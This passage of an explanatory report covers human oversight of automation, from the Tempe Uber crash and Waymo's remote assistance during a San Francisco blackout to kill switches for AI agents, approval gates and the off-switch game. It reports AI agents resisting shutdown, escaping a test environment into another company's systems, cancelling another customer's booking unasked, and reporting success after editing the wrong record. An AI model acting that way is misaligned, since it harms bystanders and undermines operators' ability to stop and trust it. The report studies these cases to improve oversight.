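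Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision entirely, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber's rules required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

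The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped the car in time. The 1.9-second limit looks cautious, because the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds. The statistical model by Zhang and colleagues gives an average takeover time of about 1.8 seconds in an urgent situation for a supervising driver who has no other task and receives no warning. An operator who looked up a second before impact could not have prevented the crash, but an attentive one probably would have.

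Uber had also removed other layers of protection. Its system switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not give investigators any records of phone checks.

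The operator could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen, so unlike the 737 MAX crews, she did not depend on the faulty system for information. But the system's usual performance may well have affected how closely she watched the road. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times herself. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

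### Whether a human override adds safety or shifts blame

Supporters of human override argue that people can catch failures nobody foresaw, and that an extra chance to catch them can only help. The Lion Air crew that recovered is good evidence for the first claim. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes a more qualified case for people in critical infrastructure, arguing that they are better than AI at interpreting unfamiliar situations and weighing values, but that stress and information overload impair their judgement in a crisis.

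Sharma and Pursiainen therefore reject both full automation and simple human override. They would let machines balance a power grid within milliseconds but require human approval to restore service after a failure. The paper contains no measurements, but its division of work fits the time condition, because no person can act within milliseconds.

Critics reply that a human supervisor may protect the manufacturer more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

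The operator in Tempe had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have watched the road. A person who takes an unfair share of the blame can also still prevent accidents. The more serious objection to human override is that designers may weaken other protections because they are counting on the person. Uber's software delayed braking partly to let the operator take over, and Boeing classified MCAS failures as less severe because it expected pilots to correct them.

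Relying on a person to catch automation failures can make a system more dangerous. Suppose an automatic brake misses one emergency in 1,000. A designer who expects a person to catch nine misses out of ten might accept a cheaper brake that misses one in 100, since the brake and the person together would still miss one in 1,000. If the person catches only half the misses, the combination fails once in 200 emergencies, five times as often as the better brake alone.

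Human override therefore does not always add safety. It is fair to say that it mainly shifts blame when the person has too little time to respond, as with an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. An override is worth having when the person has enough time and can see the problem despite the fault that caused it. Even then, designers should rely on it only as far as tests with realistic failures support.

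### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct evidence supports an automatic backup that acts without waiting for the person. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on and varied the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, the same car model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

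Longer warnings also help, although most of the evidence comes from simulators. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable buffer, but this still needs testing on real roads. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. A car can also give a longer warning only if it can predict the problem. It can predict reaching the end of its mapped area, for example, but Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

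Better alerts can shorten the first steps. In Zhang and colleagues' model, adding a sound to the warning reduces a typical takeover time from 2.66 to 2.15 seconds. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) cites earlier findings that combining visual and audible warnings works better than using either alone, and that telling drivers what to do speeds up their response. The NTSB recommended cockpit systems that direct crews to the most urgent action when several alerts sound together. It based this recommendation on research into how competing alarms narrow attention, and did not report a trial of such a system.

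Keeping phones out of drivers' hands would save more time than most changes to the warning. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 44 metres during the 1.33-second delay associated with handheld devices. But Uber had already prohibited phones before the crash, so a rule without enforcement may achieve little. Afterwards, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second operator and the cameras began to address the failures in oversight, but it gave no figures showing whether operators became more attentive.

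Practice is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, but the two usually came close together, so this is weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts. The practice effect also means that published averages may be too optimistic for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis, the same people took part in several experimental conditions and so gained practice, whereas a driver on the road may face a first emergency takeover after months of uneventful trips.

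## Remote human help and safe stops for driverless fleets

When a driverless taxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from remote staff, who may be on another continent. If help does not come, the car needs somewhere safe to stop. A single event, such as a power cut, can overload the staff and leave hundreds of cars stopped in the road.

### How a car gets help

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can give a truck only information or advice. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis:

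1. The driving system meets something ambiguous and sends a request, such as a question about the scene.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The driving system checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

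The car controls its own steering and brakes throughout a request for remote help. According to Waymo, remote agents take seconds on average to answer, and its cars resolve most questions before the agent replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the companies have.

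If nobody answers a request for help, an Aurora truck is meant to make a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. Slow answers from an overloaded office are harder to handle, because the connection still works and the car may keep waiting where it is, as if its request had been refused.

### Remote advice and remote driving

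In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the network, so delay matters much more than when they only give advice. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels seven metres in 250 milliseconds, and it travels further while the driver's command is sent back. At 10 mph (16 km/h), it travels about one metre in 250 milliseconds.

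The line between the two is not quite the same at every company.

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Give advice. A special team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had done so only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

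Remote advice can still be dangerous if it is wrong. The companies told Markey that their driving systems would ignore unsafe advice, but NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case where this protection failed. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It sent a request asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

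A driving system can check a suggested path for obstacles, but when it asks a remote agent a question because its own perception is uncertain, the answer is much harder to check. In Austin, one agent's mistake cancelled a correct stop. Requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus would reduce that risk but take more of the agents' time.

### The San Francisco power cut

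On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests spiked, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

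Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added the city's records, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported the utility's timings.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 1:09 | The main outage begins; it peaks about two hours later |
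| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew's route to a burning building |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
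| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Mayor Daniel Lurie had also texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and met the state's definition of needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport agency, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

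More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, which fits the remaining 4%. The percentage is only partly reassuring because it would count a car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove on as a success. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

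The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle. SFMTA considers these counts far too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and many did not file reports.

The telephone line for emergency crews was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Crews' requests to have cars moved were therefore delayed at the same time as the cars' requests for advice.

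Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. If Waymo is right, better radio links would not have prevented the delays.

### How a backlog grows

Delays can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can clear them. Suppose ten agents take 30 seconds over each request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If a blackout raises requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 400/20 = 20 minutes.

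If requests drop to 10 a minute after the ten-minute surge, the agents reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it.

The example assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car does not send more. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each sends a request about every 13 minutes while it is moving, which again gives 60 a minute at first. The backlog stops growing when only a third of the cars are moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which the agents can handle. The other 533 cars are then stopped, and each waits about 27 minutes.

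The company would need 30 agents to keep up with 60 requests a minute. Cutting unnecessary requests by two-thirds would work as well and would probably be quicker to arrange during an emergency. Moving a car that blocks an ambulance to the front of the queue reduces its wait from 20 minutes to 30 seconds and delays each car it moves ahead of by about three seconds.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suspects that the industry manages such queues poorly. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests strictly in the order they arrive, they may advise a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting for help. Smith was speculating about the cause, but the problem would arise in any system that treats each car separately.

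### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages, but they became a hazard as the fleet grew. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo told the city that it now also has a triage system.

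These changes address the right part of the queue and should help in another blackout. They are less certain to help after an earthquake, which could also damage roads, cut the phone network and raise questions that nobody has prepared for.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that the problem did not look like a software fault in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged and more than three and a half hours after firefighters had to move one of its cars. The timing of the city's reports supports acting early, because a suspension stops new trips but does not free cars already stuck.

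In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will put fewer robotaxis on the road if necessary, which could limit the problem sooner. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Neither requirement limits how long a car may wait for an agent's advice. The Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers permits, exemptions and airports but does not rule on the blackout, and the proceeding remains open.

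### The Cruise crash and moving after a collision

A driverless car can cause harm by staying still at an unlit traffic signal, but also by moving after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

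California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to collisions. It also commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report, published in January 2024, included a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

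Pulling over is normally a better minimal risk manoeuvre than stopping in a lane, but the Cruise car attempted it without detecting where the pedestrian was. According to Waymo's letter, its cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, even if no agent has confirmed it. Pulling over after a collision is safe only if the car can establish that nobody is underneath or touching it.

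The NTSB describes a more cautious sequence after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child had already walked to the side of the road with minor injuries. Waiting for a person to check the scene may block a lane for several minutes, but after a collision the delay is usually justified.

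### Stopping on freeways, and the 2026 restrictions

A stopped car is especially dangerous on a freeway. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 27 metres from 25 mph. A car stopped just beyond a bend may therefore cause a serious crash on a freeway but be a minor obstruction on a city street.

Waymo's robotaxis started using California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones instead of stopping. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July.

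On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company said that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

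Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error. Waymo's agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, so a car that fails to detect a closed road may never request help. Continuous monitoring would bring back the attention problems of safety drivers, and each person would probably have to watch several cars. The ban narrows the cars' operational design domain, which protects road workers without relying on the cars to detect their own errors. It came only after the earlier recall had failed to solve the problem.

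### Who bears the risk when a fleet stops

A car that stops when it is uncertain avoids the risk of a wrong manoeuvre but may create a different risk for other people. In San Francisco, those people included a patient waiting for an ambulance and firefighters who had to move cars. Waymo reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, which is a large benefit, but crash statistics do not include harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed.

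Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably class it as Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than Level 4, which is supposed to reach safety by itself.

A stop that is reasonably safe for one car can be dangerous when many cars in a fleet stop at once. Suppose each of 829 cars gets stuck for ten minutes once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others. On average, only 0.14 cars would be stuck at any moment, so one recovery crew could probably cope. But a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many cars, can stop hundreds together. They then block one another, other traffic and the crews sent to retrieve them. The earlier model assumed an 85% success rate for last-resort stops, but that rate applies to one car at a time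 and leaves out these effects.

The cause of a mass stop can also lie inside the company. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped cars.

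A stopped driverless car is in a safe state only if other drivers can see it in time and get past it, nobody is underneath it, and someone can move it before it blocks an emergency vehicle. The last condition depends on how many other cars need moving at the same time. An operator could limit its fleet to the number of cars it can clear from the road within a set time. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, has called for regulators to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, which would be a good way to test that limit.

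## Stopping AI agents that act through many systems

A stopped robotaxi stays where it is until somebody moves it, but an AI agent that works through software may be running in several places at once, and some of the work it started will carry on without it. An operator has to stop the agent in all of those places and then deal separately with what it has already done.

### Why ending one process may not stop the work

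Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and schedules payments through the company's bank. At two o'clock an accountant sees that it has been paying a fraudulent supplier and shuts the program down. Payments may continue all the same:

- The company runs a second copy of the agent at busy times, and that copy is still working through the invoices. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops.
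- The agent has already scheduled a batch of payments for three o'clock, and the bank will send them on time.
- The agent has delegated some invoices to another firm's agent, which has its own access to the bank and has received no instruction to stop.
- The agent has set up a monthly standing order, which the bank will pay without any agent.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes between an AI model and the programs around it. When somebody asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the email. These programs are conventional software, so people can stop them by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. But one agent may use many such programs, and several companies may control them.

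Telling the model to stop works only if the model complies, and experiments have found that models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down. A dependable stop therefore has to act on something the model cannot alter.

A model can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. This was a spurious activation, and checking the stranger's identity would have prevented it.

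### Where a stop can act

An AI kill switch is an emergency stop for an AI system. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the switch can act at many levels, from chips to software. Each level has an owner who has the technical means to carry out a stop and may be neither the AI's developer nor its user.

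Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in interim advice published on 20 August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so they should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its link to the model. The table applies these ideas to an agent like the one that pays suppliers.

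| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | The company using the agent | Ends the program that carries out the model's requests | Other copies, queued work and delegated tasks |
| Credentials | The company and the services that accept them | Removes access to accounts | Sessions that have not yet expired; requests already accepted |
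| Network | The company or its network provider | Blocks connections | Work inside the blocked area; jobs already passed to outside services |
| Model service | The model's provider | Stops supplying the model's output | Scripts the agent has already written; copies that use another model |
| Hardware | The data-centre operator | Disconnects chips or whole sites | Copies at other sites; outside services |

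Credentials are the passwords, digital keys and open sessions that let an agent use an account. The NCSC counts them as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything the agent could damage. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can cut off one agent without locking out its staff. It also recommends making credentials expire as soon as is practical.

Some services check only whether a credential has expired, so an agent can keep using them after the company closes its account. If a credential lasts an hour and the company closes the account just after the agent renews it, the agent could continue for almost an hour, taking about 1,800 actions at one every two seconds. With a five-minute credential, it could take at most 150. A short-lived credential works like a dead man's switch, since access ends unless something keeps renewing the credential.

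The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. Its strictest level allows no outside network access and keeps the model on the organisation's own computers, so the organisation can cut off the model without asking another company.

Some firms sell tools that can stop AI agents at more than one level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence. At the hardware level, the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence. Such a chip would fail safe by shutting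 down if its licence lapsed, but a fault in the licensing system could also stop many harmless programs.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that every level allows both narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything. Broader stops cause more disruption, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and that company stopped them without knowing whose they were.

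Before ordering a stop, someone therefore has to find out where the activity is coming from, what the least disruptive measure to end it is, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Settling some of these questions beforehand saves time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC advice to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The August advice also encourages organisations to label their agents' network traffic so that outsiders can trace it to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

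### Stopping a payment and undoing it

The effect of a stop depends on how far the agent's action has gone. If the agent has only drafted a payment, shutting down the agent prevents the payment. If the payment is in the bank's queue, somebody has to cancel it there. Once the money has reached the supplier's account, no stop at any level will bring it back. The company has to persuade the supplier to return it or ask a bank or court to recover it, and a fraudulent supplier may already have moved it.

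Stopping an agent can remove the access needed to undo what it has done. If a company revokes the only credentials that can cancel queued payments, those payments will still go out. A person should therefore have a separate login for cancelling payments and requesting refunds.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause errors. If the agent is stopped after it pays an invoice but before it marks the invoice as paid, whoever takes over may pay it again. A safe state for this agent is one in which no new payments go out and the company's records match the bank's, and reaching that state takes longer than ending the agent's process.

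A delay before each payment becomes final would give people more time to intervene. If the agent makes 20 payments an hour and the accountant takes 45 minutes to notice a problem, 15 payments will already have gone through. If the bank holds every payment for an hour, the accountant can still cancel all 15, but legitimate payments will also arrive an hour late.

The same problem has occurred with a much more ordinary task. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent about moving up. The agent removed the person at the front of the list without being told to. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the cancelled place. A stop button would have come too late, but the booking system would have prevented the harm if it had checked whether the agent was allowed to cancel another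 customer's reservation.

### Two tests of limits on an agent's actions

One way to prevent such harm is to let the model propose actions and have separate software decide which to carry out. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tests this in a business application for managing clients, tasks and invoices. Each permitted action has a typed contract, which specifies the information the action needs, who may request it and what the software must check first. The software shows the model only the actions available to the current user. It asks for clarification when a request is incomplete or ambiguous, and it requires a person's approval before carrying out sensitive tasks.

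Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks twice, once with all these protections on and once with the permission filter, input checks and approval step off.

| Result | Protections on | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks needing a person's help after the initial request | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time per routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

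The application's own security blocked several unauthorised actions even with the protections off. The two actions that got through affected the wrong client record. In one scenario, a user asked to change "John's" phone number when three clients were called John. The user had permission and the request was correctly formatted, so ordinary security checks would not have blocked it. With the protections on, the software listed all three clients and asked which one the user meant. Without them, the model picked the wrong one and reported success. A kill switch would have been little help, because the user noticed the mistake only after the model had changed the record.

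The protections also helped the agent complete more tasks, partly because a message naming the missing information was more useful to the model than a general error. But the trial used one application and one small model, and ran each task once in each condition. A true rate of about 11% could still produce zero unsafe actions in 25 tasks. Even if the protections had made no difference, there was about a one-in-four chance that both unsafe actions would occur in the unprotected runs. The result is more convincing for the permission filter, because fixed code enforces it regardless of what the model proposes. Spotting ambiguous requests was less reliable, working in three cases out of four.

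In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar separation for an agent that controls a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Software outside the agent checks each proposed action, monitors it while it runs and can interrupt it. Where the robot shares space with people, riskier actions also need a person's approval. The system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, while a version without the approval requirement allowed them all.

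The simulation granted or refused approval at random. The test therefore shows that the gate enforces a decision, but does not measure whether a person would make the right one, and automation bias could lead people to approve too many actions. A gate also has to identify which actions need review. In the wider test, 17 of 507 unauthorised actions passed the initial checks, mostly because the same action was acceptable in one setting and forbidden in another.

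Monitoring was much less effective once an action had started. The system detected 61.3% of violations, and unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases. It detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it used the proximity signal only in settings marked as shared with people. These figures depend heavily on the researchers' inputs, because the simulation gave each setting a fixed chance of detecting a violation. Raising that chance from zero to one raised detection from zero to 96.4%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checks before and during an action do different jobs than it is of the rates a real robot would achieve.

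### The off-switch game

An approval gate forces an agent to wait for a person to approve its action. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would choose to wait without being forced. In their off-switch game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to allow it. The agent's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is, so the person's decision gives it useful information.

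Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being good, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of being bad, worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes:

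0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting when 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so the person's error rate, e, has to be below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 at an error rate of 0.1 but only 1 at an error rate of 0.5, where the agent does better to act on its own judgement. Waiting may also reduce the value of deferring. If it reduces that value by 1, the error rate has to be below 0.3.

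The 0.4 threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong. More generally, if the agent thinks an action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. In this version of the game, the agent should defer whenever e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

This gives an overconfident agent too little reason to defer. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, and the person errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. If the true probability is 60%, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. Making agents more capable does not solve this unless their confidence also matches how often they are right.

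A person who approves everything makes deferring worth 2, the same as acting at once. Such a person adds delay but no protection.

The off-switch game also assumes that the agent is trying to satisfy the person. An agent with a different fixed goal gains nothing from the person's veto. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that ordinary numerical rewards cannot make disobeying a shutdown command always wrong, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would have to rank obedience to the command above every other goal, and the surrounding systems would still have to reach a safe state once the agent stopped. The game is a good argument for building agents that are uncertain about what people want, but it does not replace stops that work without the agent's cooperation.

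### Perez's study of incidents without a stop

Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models from rival companies classified each incident separately. Perez settled some of the disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed in advance. Excluding incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

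In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, platforms, regulators or courts, and only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system.

A stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 incidents. Perez judged that a stop was possible but absent in the other 632. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology, and 126 lacked the technology itself.

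The pattern was different for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. The missing element was technical in 30 of 35 such cases, but most of these cases involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping them.

The 80% figure can't be read as the failure rate of AI stops, because the database collects harms and a stop that prevents one is less likely to appear in it. The classifications are also uncertain. The models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting. The number of legal gaps is large partly because of a decision to count harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal problems.

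The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not, because the harm was already complete. The study is good evidence that built-in cut-offs rarely feature in reported incidents, but the exact percentages deserve less weight.

### Laws and proposals on AI shutdown

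Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover systems already in operation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system's provider must build in this capability, and the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee it. That organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. No public authority can order someone to press the button, although authorities can restrict or recall systems through other powers.

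The AI Act became law in 2024. Most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so imposing a general duty on companies would normally require legislation. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the order among recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

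The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by requiring developers above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After certain defined types of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran.

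The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The case for and against mandated switches

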